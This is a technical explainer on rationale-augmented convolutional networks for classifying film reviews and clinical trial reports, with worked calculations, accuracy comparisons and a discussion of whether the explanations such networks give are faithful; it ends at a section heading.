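# Rationale augmentation in convolutional neural networks: training classifiers on human reasons, and whether their explanations are faithful

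## What a rationale is and how a convolutional network classifies text

Rationale augmentation trains a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories, on people's reasons as well as their answers. In ordinary training, the classifier receives examples with their correct labels, such as film reviews labeled by whether they recommend the film. Rationale augmentation adds the passages that a person marked as support for the label, such as a sentence complaining about the pacing. Researchers call these passages rationales. For an image classifier, a rationale is a region of the picture. Some programs also select rationales themselves, so the term "human rationale" refers to one that a person marked.

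People who use the method hope to get better accuracy from the same number of examples, and a classifier that can show users which part of the input led to a decision. Zhang, Marshall and Wallace (2016), in *Rationale-Augmented Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, built what they describe as the first neural network for text that learns from rationales. It estimates how likely each sentence is to be a rationale, gives the likely ones more weight, and can display them next to the label. Displaying these sentences doesn't establish that they decided the label, which is harder to determine.

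Two other techniques have similar names. Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as the mirror image of a photograph; *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) covers methods for images, text and graphs. It does not require anyone to say why an example has its label. "Rationale-augmented" prompting concerns language models, the programs that continue a text word by word. In *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) put four to six solved examples into a model's instructions, each with a short written reason before the answer, and had the model write its own reasons before answering, without further training. Such written reasons are often called "rationales" too, as *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) notes, but their words need not occur in the input, whereas a rationale in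 rationale augmentation is always a piece of the input.

### The one-layer network for text

Convolutional neural networks (CNNs) come from computer vision. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Sentence Classification* (Kim, 2014) showed that a very small CNN, with a single layer of filters, classifies sentences well. Zhang and colleagues built on Kim's design.

The network computes with numbers, so each word first becomes a list of numbers, called its word vector. Kim used vectors of 300 numbers that other researchers had computed from 100 billion words of Google News. Words that people use in similar ways have similar vectors, even if their meanings differ. The nearest neighbour of "bad" in these vectors is "good", presumably because the two fit the same places in a sentence. When Kim adjusted the vectors during training on film reviews, the nearest neighbour of "bad" became "terrible". The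 vectors of a text form a matrix with one row per word.

A filter is a smaller grid of numbers, as wide as the word vectors and a few rows high. It slides down the matrix one row at a time, so a filter three rows high covers every run of three successive words. At each position *i* the network multiplies every number in the filter by the number beneath it, adds up the products, adds a constant *b*, and passes the sum through a simple function *f*:

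c_i = f(w · x_i + b)

Here *w* stands for the numbers in the filter and x_i for the word vectors the filter covers at that position. In Kim's experiments, *f* replaces negative values with zero and leaves other values unchanged.

Suppose the sentence is "a dull plot but great acting" and each word vector has only two numbers: a (0.1, 0.0), dull (−0.8, 0.3), plot (0.1, 0.6), but (0.0, −0.1), great (0.9, 0.2), acting (0.2, 0.7). Suppose also that the filter has two rows, (1, 0) above (0, 1), and that *b* is zero. The filter then adds the first number of one word's vector to the second number of the next word's vector.

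| Words covered | Sum | After negatives become zero |
|---|---|---|
| a dull | 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| dull plot | −0.8 + 0.6 = −0.2 | 0 |
| plot but | 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 | 0 |
| but great | 0.0 + 0.2 = 0.2 | 0.2 |
| great acting | 0.9 + 0.7 = 1.6 | 1.6 |

The network keeps only the largest of the five values, 1.6. This step, called max pooling, leaves one number per filter however long the text is. Kim used 100 filters for each of three heights (three, four and five words), so every text became a vector of 300 numbers.

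The last layer turns that vector into a label. It computes a score for each class by multiplying each filter's pooled value by that class's weight for the filter and adding the results. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities that sum to one. Suppose a second filter has a pooled value of 0.9, from "dull plot", and the weights for the two filters are +1 and −1 for the favourable class and −1 and +1 for the unfavourable class. The scores are 0.7 and −0.7, and softmax gives probabilities of about 0.80 and 0.20, so the network labels the sentence favourable.

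Training sets the numbers in the filters. It starts from arbitrary values and adjusts them, together with the weights of the last layer, in small steps that raise the probability of the correct label on the training examples. Kim's best version reached 81.5 per cent accuracy on single sentences from film reviews, and his networks beat the best published results on four of seven tasks. Accuracy also varies by chance between training runs. In *A Sensitivity Analysis of (and Practitioners' Guide to) Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wallace (2015) trained the same design repeatedly on the same film sentences with the same settings, and its average accuracy ranged from 80.7 to 81.6 per cent. A gain of half a point from a new method may therefore not be a real improvement.

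### Why the pooled vector is not an explanation

In the worked example, the last layer received the number 1.6 rather than the words "great acting", so any other pair of words whose relevant numbers add up to 1.6 would have had the same effect.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, found that a single filter often responds to more than one kind of phrase, so a high value cannot reliably serve as a label for one kind. A filter in a network trained on Yelp reviews gave high values to phrases like "was super intriguing" and also to phrases that begin with "go wrong", which in those reviews nearly always follows "can't" or "won't". Both kinds of phrase are praise, but they have no words in common, and the value alone does not distinguish them.

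Max pooling also always returns a value, even when the text contains nothing relevant. Had the example sentence ended after "plot", the filter would have kept 0.4 from "a dull", which is weak evidence for a favourable review. Jacovi and colleagues call such values accidental. In one favourable product review, a filter that counted towards the negative class kept the phrase "looking and offers" because no other phrase scored higher. To see how common this is, they set a threshold for each filter in a film-review network and replaced every pooled value below it with zero. This removed about 44 per cent of the values, and accuracy rose slightly.

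An analyst can still trace each pooled value in the vector back to the phrase that produced it. Because the last layer only multiplies and adds, the analyst can also use its weights to calculate exactly how far that value moved each class's score. Jacovi and colleagues split the values word by word. One of their filters gave "is extremely useful" 9.5 and "is not useful" only 2.86, since "not" in the middle position contributed −3.4. The calculation is therefore open to inspection, but inspecting it yields several hundred fragments, many of them accidental, each with a number attached.

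The problem is worse for long documents, because the basic network treats a document as one long sentence. The medical trial reports that Zhang and colleagues used have about 300 sentences of ten words each, so each filter keeps one phrase out of roughly 3,000 words. A doctor who wants to know why the program called a trial unreliable needs a sentence or two from the report, but the basic network has no way to select them.

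### Where human rationales came from

The idea of collecting people's reasons for their labels is older than the text CNN. Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko (2007) motivated it in *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* with the credit assignment problem. A review contains hundreds of words but has only one label, so a learning program needs many reviews to identify which words were responsible for it. An annotator forms an opinion about which words matter while reading the review, and could highlight them at the same time.

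They took 2,000 film reviews from the Internet Movie Database, half of them favourable, and one author marked rationales in 1,800. The annotator's instructions were to highlight words and phrases that showed whether someone should see the film, and to skim sections such as the plot summary. One sample rationale was "The romance was enchanting". The annotator marked an average of about 8.5 passages per review.

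Zaidan and Eisner (2008) explain in *Modeling Annotators* why they asked people to highlight passages rather than rate the words or other features that the program uses. A feature often has no value on its own, and some features, such as convolution filters, mean nothing to a human reader. They also argue that highlighted passages can be reused with other programs, and eight years later Zhang and colleagues trained their network on the same film-review rationales.

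The classifier of 2007 was a support vector machine (SVM), here a linear classifier, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words that occur in a review. A positive total means "favourable". Write *x* for the review, as a list of which words occur in it, *w* for the weights, and *y* for the correct label, +1 or −1. Ordinary training looks for weights that put every review on the right side by a margin of at least 1:

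y (w · x) ≥ 1 − ξ

The slack ξ lets an awkward review fall short, at a price that training tries to keep low. Zaidan and colleagues then made "contrast" copies of each review, every copy with one highlighted passage deleted, and added a constraint for each copy *v*:

y (w · x − w · v) ≥ μ (1 − ξ′)

The score must fall by at least μ when the passage is removed, again with some slack ξ′. The classifier only has to be less confident about the copy than about the review, and may label the copy correctly or incorrectly. Because the score is a sum, the words that the review and the copy share cancel out of the difference, leaving the weights of the words that appear only in the passage. If the passage is "the romance was enchanting", from a favourable review in which "romance" and "enchanting" occur nowhere else, those two words together must push the score towards "favourable" by at least μ (apart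 from a scaling for length). The copies resemble data augmentation, except that a person chose what to delete and the copy is not added to the training set as another favourable review.

With 1,600 training reviews, the constraint raised accuracy from 88.5 to 92.2 per cent, removing about a third of the errors. When only half of those reviews had rationales, accuracy was still 91.7 per cent.

Zaidan and colleagues timed four annotators, two of them authors and two paid students, and report that highlighting rationales roughly doubled the annotation time for all but one student, who needed about four and a half times as long. If doubling is typical, annotating 800 reviews with rationales takes about as long as annotating 1,600 without, and the accuracies were 89.3 and 88.5 per cent respectively. That difference amounts to less than two reviews on a test set of 200. The experiment therefore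 shows that rationales help once someone has collected them, but leaves open whether collecting them is better than simply labelling more text. Zaidan and colleagues present their claim about annotators' time as a hypothesis.

The four annotators agreed fairly well about what counts as evidence. Between 75 and 91 per cent of each person's rationales overlapped with a passage that someone else had marked in the same review. But annotators could use the same words to support opposite labels. One marked "Even with its numerous flaws, the movie all comes together" in support of a favourable label, and another highlighted part of it in support of an unfavourable one.

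A much larger comparison has since gone against the hypothesis. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (Metzner, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used pathology reports in which specialists had highlighted the evidence for the site of a cancer. Adding 96,679 of these rationales to a training set of 87,252 reports, as extra short examples, raised accuracy from 88.5 to 88.8 per cent, while adding the same number of labelled reports raised it to 90.3. A second model gave the same ranking with smaller gaps. Both models were transformers, a newer kind of network, and the rationales were added as separate examples rather than through a constraint like that of 2007. The comparison also matched the number of items rather than the hours spent on them. Even so, accuracy seems a weak reason to collect rationales when unlabelled documents are plentiful, and Metzner and colleagues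 advise labelling more reports if accuracy is the goal. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (2025) describes the conditions under which rationales help as an open question.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

The other hope is that a classifier trained on reasons can explain its decisions. An explanation can be good in two senses. Plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its decision. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) criticize researchers for often conflating the two. Some authors call plausibility "persuasiveness" and faithfulness "fidelity" or "transparency". *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) adds that an explanation can be plausible even when the model's answer is wrong.

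Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a classifier with a second program attached, which learned from explanations people wrote to produce a sentence explaining each decision. Suppose the classifier rejects film reviews mainly because they mention a certain director, whose films happened to do badly in the training data. The second program has learned that people often explain negative labels by complaining about the pacing, so it produces a complaint about the pacing. Readers find this explanation plausible, but it has nothing to do with the director's name. If a different classifier gave the same labels for better reasons, the explanations need not change.

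An unfaithful explanation may be worse than none. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and mistakes the accompanying explanation for the program's actual reasoning.

Human rationales are plausible justifications, but they may not be faithful to what moved the annotator. The 2007 instructions asked for words that would persuade someone to see a film, and the person who annotated the 1,800 reviews marked support for labels that were already fixed. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) cites psychological studies in which people gave convincing reasons for choices whose outcomes had been secretly manipulated. This hardly matters for training a classifier, since a good justification points to useful words whether or not they persuaded the annotator, but it matters a great deal when similar passages are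 used to explain the classifier's own predictions.

Plausibility is also easier to measure than faithfulness, because researchers can check it against human judgment. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* (2026) describes the two usual methods, which are counting how many words a program's rationale shares with a human one and asking people whether the rationale helps them identify the label. Nobody observes the model's reasoning directly, so annotators cannot mark the correct answer for faithfulness, and researchers use indirect tests instead. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), these tests rest on different assumptions and can lead to different verdicts. Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation will be strictly faithful, since an explanation simplifies the process and loses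 part of it. They suggest asking how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. In a network that learns from human rationales, how faithful the explanation is depends on what the rest of the network does with a sentence that has received a high weight.

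## How the rationale-augmented network is built and trained

Zhang and colleagues changed the basic network so that it processes a document sentence by sentence. They called the result a rationale-augmented CNN (RA-CNN).

### From sentences to a label

RA-CNN applies filters and max pooling to each sentence separately, as Kim's network does to a whole text. It uses 20 filters for each of the heights three, four and five, so every sentence becomes a vector of 60 numbers.

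To follow the calculation by hand, suppose the network has only three filters and a film review has three sentences. The first filter responds to praise, the second to complaints and the third to plot summary, although real filters seldom match such clear categories.

| Sentence | Praise | Complaint | Plot summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel general ruins the village. | 0.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| The plot drags a little. | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
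| The acting is superb. | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

The first sentence expresses no opinion of the film, but the complaint filter responds to "ruins" anyway.

A sentence classifier now sorts the sentences into three classes. A positive rationale supports the favourable label, a negative rationale supports the unfavourable label, and every other sentence is neutral. The classifier has a list of weights w_k for each class *k*. It multiplies these weights by the sentence vector x_j to get a score for each class, and applies the softmax function to the scores:

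p_k(j) = exp(w_k · x_j) / Σ_m exp(w_m · x_j)

The denominator sums over the three classes. Suppose the weights are (2, −1, −1) for positive rationales, (−1, 2, −1) for negative rationales and (0, 0, 2) for neutral sentences. The sentence about the acting then scores 2 × 2.0 − 0.1 − 0.0 = 3.9 as a positive rationale, −1.8 as a negative rationale and 0 as a neutral sentence. Softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.98, 0.00 and 0.02.

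The sentence weight is the larger of the two rationale probabilities. RA-CNN multiplies each sentence vector by its weight and adds up the results to get the document vector *d*:

d = Σ_j max(p_pos(j), p_neg(j)) x_j

| Sentence | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Sentence weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel general ruins the village. | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| The plot drags a little. | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
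| The acting is superb. | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.98 |

The first number in the document vector is 0.05 × 0.0 + 0.55 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 2.0 = 2.07. The other two, calculated the same way, are 0.72 and 0.38.

The last layer has its own weights v_k for each document label and applies softmax again:

p(label k) = exp(v_k · d) / Σ_m exp(v_m · d)

If the weights are (1, −1, 0) for "favourable" and (−1, 1, 0) for "unfavourable", the scores are 1.35 and −1.35, and the probability of "favourable" is 0.94.

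Without the sentence weights, the three vectors would add up to (2.2, 2.6, 2.5). The scores would be −0.4 and 0.4, and the network would call the review unfavourable with a probability of 0.69, because the cruel general would count as a complaint about the film. (A network without sentence weights would learn different filters and might avoid this particular mistake.)

The sentence weight doesn't indicate which label a sentence supports. A sentence of strong praise and a complaint can both have a weight of 0.98, and they shift the prediction in opposite directions only because their vectors differ and affect the last layer's output differently.

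Zhang and colleagues also tried a sentence classifier with two classes, rationale and neutral, and it did worse. They don't say why, but the design suggests two reasons. First, a two-class classifier has to put "The acting is superb" and "The plot drags a little" in the same class, so its training doesn't teach the filters to separate praise from complaint, and the document classifier starts from those filters. Second, some sentences are plainly opinions but could support either label, such as "It is unlike anything he has made before". With three classes, the probabilities might be 0.45 positive, 0.45 negative and 0.10 neutral, which gives a weight of 0.45. With two classes, the same sentence would have a weight of about 0.90, although it gives little indication of whether the film is worth seeing.

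### Training in two stages

The network first learns to classify sentences. Sentences that a person marked in a favourable review are positive rationales, those marked in an unfavourable review are negative rationales, and unmarked sentences are neutral. Training adjusts the word vectors, the filters and the sentence classifier's weights to make the correct classes more probable.

Nearly all sentences are neutral, which makes the sentence classifier harder to train. In one of the sets of medical trial reports, people had marked about one sentence in 970, so a classifier that called everything neutral would be right 99.9 per cent of the time but find none of the marked sentences. Zhang and colleagues therefore downsampled, drawing a smaller sample before each pass through the data in which the three classes were equally common.

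Because downsampling leaves most neutral sentences out of the classifier's balanced sample, a sentence weight of 0.9 doesn't mean that a person would mark the sentence as a rationale nine times out of ten. Suppose that the classifier gives a total rationale probability of 0.9 to each of ten sentences in the sample, nine of which are rationales. The tenth is neutral, but it represents nearly 2,000 neutral sentences in the full reports. Among all sentences that would get the same score, people would have marked only about one in 200. The weights can still rank sentences well.

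In the second stage, the program trains on document labels. The word vectors and filters start from their values at the end of the sentence stage and keep changing, along with the last layer's weights. Only the sentence classifier's weights stay frozen.

The sentence weights can still change after the classifier's parameters are frozen, because the classifier multiplies those parameters by a sentence vector that depends on filters still being trained. Suppose document training changed the vector of "The plot drags a little" from (0.2, 1.0, 0.5) to (0.2, 1.4, 0.2). The sentence's probability of being a negative rationale would rise from 0.55 to 0.86, and its weight would rise too, even though no one had provided new information about which sentences are rationales. The final sentence weights therefore depend on both the human marks and whatever later helped the network predict the document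 labels.

A more common way to train one network on two tasks is to alternate between them, here a few steps on sentences and then a few on documents. Zhang and colleagues report that alternating did not work well for this model, but give no figures or cause. One possible explanation is that the sentence weights are close to arbitrary early in alternating training, so the last layer has to learn from document vectors that emphasize the wrong sentences. With two stages, the weights are already useful when document training starts.

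Training also uses dropout, which helps keep the network from memorizing its training data. At each training step, dropout sets a random share of the numbers in a vector to zero, which makes the network less likely to depend on a few filters. Zhang and colleagues dropped half of the numbers in the document vector. For the sentence vectors, they chose a share between 0 and 0.9 separately for each training set. In their experience, this choice mattered more than the other settings.

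Wallace also shared a second version of the program, *rationale-CNN*, on the code-hosting site GitHub under the account name bwallace, but the published results come from the first version. His settings for film reviews include 15 passes over the sentences, 200 over the documents and a dropout share of 0.7 for sentence vectors. He warns that the network is "rather sensitive" to the dropout share. The settings also limit sentences to 20 words, slightly less than the average length in the reviews, so the program may show a user a sentence without having processed all of its words.

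### Two networks that learn without rationales

If RA-CNN beats the basic CNN, it could be because of the human rationales or just because it processes documents sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues built two more networks to separate these possibilities.

Like RA-CNN, Doc-CNN computes sentence vectors with filters and adds them up, but it gives every sentence a weight of 1. In informal tests, adding the vectors worked better than averaging them.

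AT-CNN does have sentence weights, but it learns them from the document labels alone. It uses an attention mechanism, a part of a network that computes how much weight each piece of the input should have. Zhang and colleagues adapted theirs from a 2016 network by other researchers. It first transforms each sentence vector:

u_j = tanh(W x_j + b)

Here *W* is a grid of learned numbers, *b* is a list of learned constants, and tanh squeezes every result into the range from −1 to 1. AT-CNN then multiplies u_j by another learned vector, *c*, which gives the sentence a score, and softmax turns the scores of all the sentences in the document into weights:

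α_j = exp(c · u_j) / Σ_i exp(c · u_i)

The document vector is again a weighted sum:

d = Σ_j α_j x_j

These equations do not use the human marks. If giving more weight to "The acting is superb" would have made the correct label more probable, training adjusts *W*, *b* and *c* slightly to increase that weight. After enough documents, AT-CNN may give more weight to sentences of opinion, or to other sentences that happen to help predict the labels.

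Zhang and colleagues describe RA-CNN as a supervised version of attention, because it learns where to put weight from people's marks. For future work, they suggest a hybrid that would learn attention weights as AT-CNN does, but with a training penalty whenever those weights disagree with the human marks.

AT-CNN is an imperfect control because its weights always add up to 1. If the three sentences in the example scored 0, 1 and 2, their weights would be 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and adding a fourth sentence would reduce all three. RA-CNN's weights in the example add up to 1.58, and in a review with ten clear complaints they could add up to nearly 10. RA-CNN therefore produces a much larger document vector for ten complaints than for one, while AT-CNN computes an average and loses the count. Averaging also did worse than adding in the informal tests of Doc-CNN, so some of RA-CNN's advantage over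 AT-CNN may come from this difference rather than from the rationales.

### Clinical trials and film reviews

Zhang and colleagues used five datasets. One consists of 1,800 film reviews that Zaidan and colleagues had annotated. RA-CNN works with whole sentences, so a sentence counted as a rationale if it contained any words the annotators had marked. On average, 8 of the roughly 33 sentences in a review were rationales.

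The other four datasets concern medical research. In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients by chance to different treatments, and flaws in the procedure can bias the result. Each dataset asks whether the risk of one kind of bias is low:

- random sequence generation: whether the assignment was truly random;
- allocation concealment: whether the person who assigned patients could know in advance which group came next;
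- blinding of participants and personnel: whether patients and staff knew who was receiving which treatment;
- blinding of outcome assessment: whether the people who measured the results knew.

*RobotReviewer* (Marshall, Kuiper and Wallace, 2015) took both the labels and the rationales from reviews of medical evidence by Cochrane, a non-profit organization, so nobody read the trial reports specifically to mark rationales. Cochrane's reviewers rate each trial as being at low, high or unclear risk of each kind of bias, and they often justify the rating with a quotation from the trial report. For example, one reviewer rated allocation concealment as high risk and quoted "using a table of random numbers".

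Marshall and colleagues obtained 12,808 trial reports as PDF files and had a program search each one for the reviewers' quotations. They labeled a sentence as a rationale if it contained the exact quoted text, and labeled all other sentences as irrelevant to that kind of bias. They grouped "unclear" risk of bias with "high" risk, as medical reviewers often do.

This method takes little effort, and the sentences it marks are usually relevant. It misses many other relevant sentences because reviewers tend to quote only the best one or two, and because a quotation that differs slightly from the PDF's text matches nothing. A reviewer may also have chosen "unclear" because the report doesn't mention the matter, which leaves nothing to quote.

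| Dataset | Documents | Sentences per document | Rationales per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sequence generation | 8,399 | 300 | 0.31 |
| Allocation concealment | 11,512 | 297 | 0.15 |
| Blinding of participants and personnel | 7,997 | 296 | 0.21 |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 2,706 | 309 | 0.20 |
| Film reviews | 1,800 | 32.6 | 8.0 |

Each trial dataset averages 0.31 or fewer rationales per report, so at least two-thirds of its reports contain no marked sentence. The sentence classifier treats every sentence in those reports as neutral, including any that a doctor would call decisive.

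Downsampling probably limits the damage from relevant sentences that no reviewer quoted. If every report contained three of them, they would make up only about one per cent of the sentences labelled neutral, so a random sample would include few. The small number of example rationales may be a bigger problem. All the reports on blinding of outcome assessment together contain about 540 marked sentences, compared with some 14,000 in the film reviews.

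Other researchers can check the film results more easily than the trial results. The film reviews come with the public version of the program, while the *Risk of Bias training data* (2017) files are available only on request.

### Accuracy

Zhang and colleagues measured accuracy by cross-validation. They divided the trial reports into five parts and the film reviews into nine, trained on all parts but one, tested on the part left out, and repeated this until they had tested on every part. For the neural networks, they ran this procedure five times and averaged the results.

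The comparison also included four SVMs, the kind of linear classifier that Zaidan and colleagues had used. Two learned from labels alone; one took single words as input, and the other took single words and word pairs. The third used the 2007 contrast method. The fourth, a "multi-task" SVM by Marshall and colleagues, learned about several kinds of bias together and also used the marked sentences. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

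| Method | Random sequence generation | Allocation concealment | Blinding of participants | Blinding of outcome assessment | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM, single words | 72.16 | 72.81 | 72.80 | 65.85 | 86.44 |
| SVM, words and pairs | 74.82 | 73.62 | 75.13 | 67.29 | 86.94 |
| SVM with rationales | 72.54 | 74.11 | 75.15 | 66.29 | 88.89 |
| Multi-task SVM | 76.15 | 74.03 | 76.33 | 67.50 | – |
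| Basic CNN | 72.50 | 72.16 | 75.03 | 63.76 | 85.59 |
| Doc-CNN | 72.60 | 72.92 | 74.24 | 63.64 | 87.14 |
| AT-CNN | 74.14 | 73.66 | 74.29 | 63.34 | 86.69 |
| RA-CNN | 77.42 | 76.14 | 76.47 | 69.67 | 90.43 |
| Human estimate | 85.00 | 80.00 | 78.10 | 83.20 | – |

RA-CNN has the highest accuracy of any program on all five datasets. Its lead over the other neural networks is too large to be explained by random variation between training runs. On film reviews, the accuracy of its five runs ranged from 90.11 to 91.00 per cent, while the best run of Doc-CNN reached 87.60. RA-CNN made about a quarter fewer errors than Doc-CNN.

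RA-CNN's lead over the multi-task SVM is less certain. On blinding of participants the two differ by 0.14 points, and RA-CNN's runs varied by 0.6, so that result is a tie. Both models learned from the marked sentences. The SVMs generally did well, and on all four trial datasets the SVM with word pairs beat every neural network that did not weight sentences. Zhang and colleagues think that in documents of several hundred sentences, most of the benefit comes from modelling which sentences matter.

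The AT-CNN results support this only in part. Learning sentence weights from document labels raised accuracy over Doc-CNN by 1.5 points on random sequence generation and by 0.7 on allocation concealment. It made almost no difference on blinding of participants, and accuracy fell slightly on the other two datasets. A few thousand document labels often seem to provide too little information to find the important sentences among 300.

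Human marks helped on every dataset, and most on the one with the fewest marks. On blinding of outcome assessment, RA-CNN beat AT-CNN by 6.3 points, compared with 2.2 to 3.7 points on the other datasets. This was also the trial dataset with the fewest documents, so there was less to learn from the labels alone.

In 2007 Zaidan and colleagues reported 92.2 per cent for the contrast method, more than RA-CNN's 90.43, but on a single set of 200 film reviews. When Zhang and colleagues reimplemented the method and tested it on all 1,800 annotated reviews by cross-validation, it reached 88.89 per cent. The 3.3-point difference amounts to six or seven of the 200 reviews, so the older figure may be partly due to an easy test set.

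The human estimates also come from a different test. Some trials appear in more than one Cochrane review and so have two separate risk-of-bias assessments. Marshall and colleagues treated one assessment as correct and counted how often the other agreed with it. Zhang and colleagues measured the programs' accuracy on each full dataset, and they warn that the human and program results are not directly comparable.

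The multi-task SVM's scores give an idea of how much the choice of trials matters. On blinding of participants, Marshall and colleagues' version for the same four kinds of bias scored 73.7 per cent on the trials with two assessments, while Zhang and colleagues report 76.33 per cent in cross-validation. This difference of about 2.6 points is larger than the 1.6 points between RA-CNN and the human estimate, so the table does not show that RA-CNN had nearly caught up with people on this question.

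Marshall and colleagues point out that two human reviews of the same trial often come from the same group, with shared editors or authors, which would raise their agreement above that of independent reviewers. They also treat human agreement as an upper limit for a program, although a program could in principle exceed it. If two reviewers each judge 90 per cent of trials correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree on 82 per cent, but a program that was always right would agree with either of them on 90 per cent.

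The gap on blinding of outcome assessment, 69.67 against 83.20, is too wide to explain this way, even though the human figure comes from only about 250 trials. Marshall and colleagues suggest that their own program is weak there partly because a trial may measure one outcome with blinding and another without it, while the program gives a single answer for the whole report.

### Text classification since 2016

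These scores are now of historical interest, because transformers lead in ordinary classification with a fixed list of labels. The two main kinds are encoders and large language models. Encoders such as BERT and RoBERTa are trained on a large body of general text, and a developer then fine-tunes them (trains them further) on labelled examples of the task. Large language models usually receive instructions, perhaps with a few examples, and answer without further training.

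Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared encoders with language models on four standard datasets. On a larger collection of reviews from the Internet Movie Database, with 25,000 for training, the best encoder reached 94.8 per cent accuracy and the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 96.5. The two kinds of model tied on short passages from film reviews. Encoders did better at sorting news articles by topic, 94.6 to 91.4 per cent, and slightly better at sorting encyclopedia entries. Classifying a million film reviews cost about 33 dollars with the best encoder and between 840 and 2,100 dollars with the language models. Newer language models may do better, but these tasks leave little room for improvement.

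The ranking changes on harder tasks. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Do BERT-Like Bidirectional Models Still Perform Better on Text Classification* that fine-tuned encoders were best at detecting Chinese hate speech disguised with emojis or similar-sounding words. But a small classifier that used a language model's internal values was best at judging whether a statement was true. It was right 89 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for the best encoder, presumably because the task requires knowledge of the world that a few thousand training examples can't supply.

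A 2025 survey, *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification*, still places language models well behind fine-tuned ones, but its examples include systems as old as GPT-3, and the film-review result shows that this ranking does not always hold. Researchers have also tried language models on the task for which Marshall and colleagues collected their data. *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias* compares ChatGPT's ratings of trials with those of Cochrane reviewers. ChatGPT received only the part of each report that describes the methods.

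### Accuracy and faithfulness

RA-CNN learns from human annotations which sentences matter and makes fewer mistakes, but its higher accuracy isn't evidence that it uses those sentences or that its explanations are faithful. Accuracy depends only on the labels a network assigns. Two networks that assign the same labels have the same accuracy, even if one relies on the reviewer's opinions and the other on the names in the cast list.

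The training procedure makes the inference weaker still. Human rationales initially determine the sentence weights, but they also shape the filters and word vectors that document training starts from. Filters that already distinguish praise from complaint might raise accuracy even if every sentence had a weight of 1. The rationales would then have improved the network, but the improvement would not depend on the sentence weights or on the explanation that users see. Starting Doc-CNN from the sentence-stage filters would show how much of the gain comes from the filters alone, but Zhang and colleagues report no such experiment.

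Zaidan and colleagues found in 2007 that the parts of film reviews marked as rationales and the unmarked parts both helped their classifier to learn. A network could therefore become more accurate by making better use of unmarked sentences while displaying only the sentences with the highest weights. Zhang and colleagues hold that those sentences are, "by construction", the ones that most influenced the label. Accuracy figures cannot test this claim, because it concerns the arithmetic inside the network.

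## What the sentence weights show about a decision

Zhang and colleagues make their "by construction" claim twice, but rank the sentences differently each time. When describing the design, they say that if the network classifies a document as positive, it relied most on the sentences with the highest p_pos. When showing examples, they rank sentences by weight, which is the larger of p_pos and p_neg. Later explanations have used the weights. Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019), in *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, showed people the three sentences with the largest weights in each film review. RobotReviewer, which by 2019 combined RA-CNN with the multi-task SVM, highlights passages in trial reports. Soboczenski, Trikalinos and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning to help researchers evaluate biases in clinical trials*, say these passages "most strongly support" its classification.

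The network's equations are enough to check the claim. Zhang and colleagues did not publish the derivation below, but it starts from the equations in their paper.

### What one sentence adds to the score

With two labels, the network chooses the one with the higher score, so its decision depends only on the difference between the two scores. Call this difference the margin, *M*:

M = (v_fav − v_unf) · d

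A positive margin means "favourable", and the probability of that label is 1 / (1 + e^−M). If r_j stands for the weight of sentence *j*, writing out the weighted sum *d* gives

M = Σ_j r_j (v_fav − v_unf) · x_j

The margin is therefore a sum with one term for each sentence. That term is the sentence contribution, c_j:

c_j = r_j m_j, where m_j = (v_fav − v_unf) · x_j

The number m_j is what the sentence would add if its weight were 1. Call it the sentence's own margin. In the earlier example of a three-sentence film review, v_fav − v_unf is (2, −2, 0), which gives these values:

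| Sentence | Sentence weight | Own margin | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cruel general ruins the village. | 0.05 | −3.0 | −0.15 |
| The plot drags a little. | 0.55 | −1.6 | −0.88 |
| The acting is superb. | 0.98 | 3.8 | 3.72 |

The contributions add up to 2.69, which gives the same probability of 0.94 as before.

Deleting a sentence from the document removes exactly its contribution from the margin. Without "The acting is superb", the margin is 2.69 − 3.72 = −1.03, and the probability of "favourable" drops to 0.26. This works because RA-CNN encodes each sentence separately, so the other sentence vectors stay the same, and because each weight depends only on its own sentence, so the other weights stay the same too. (The published equations have no constant in the last layer. A program that had one would add the same amount to the margin of every document, which would leave the contributions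 unchanged.)

In RA-CNN, adding sentence j changes the margin by c_j, whichever other sentences are present. Researchers often divide up a prediction by Shapley values, which come from game theory. A sentence's Shapley value is the average change in the score from adding it to a growing selection of the others, over every possible order. Computing this exactly takes far too long for most networks, but in RA-CNN the change is the same in every order, so the Shapley value is c_j. Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, proved a similar result for networks that divide a microscope slide of tissue into patches and add up a score for each patch.

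### Deletion in AT-CNN

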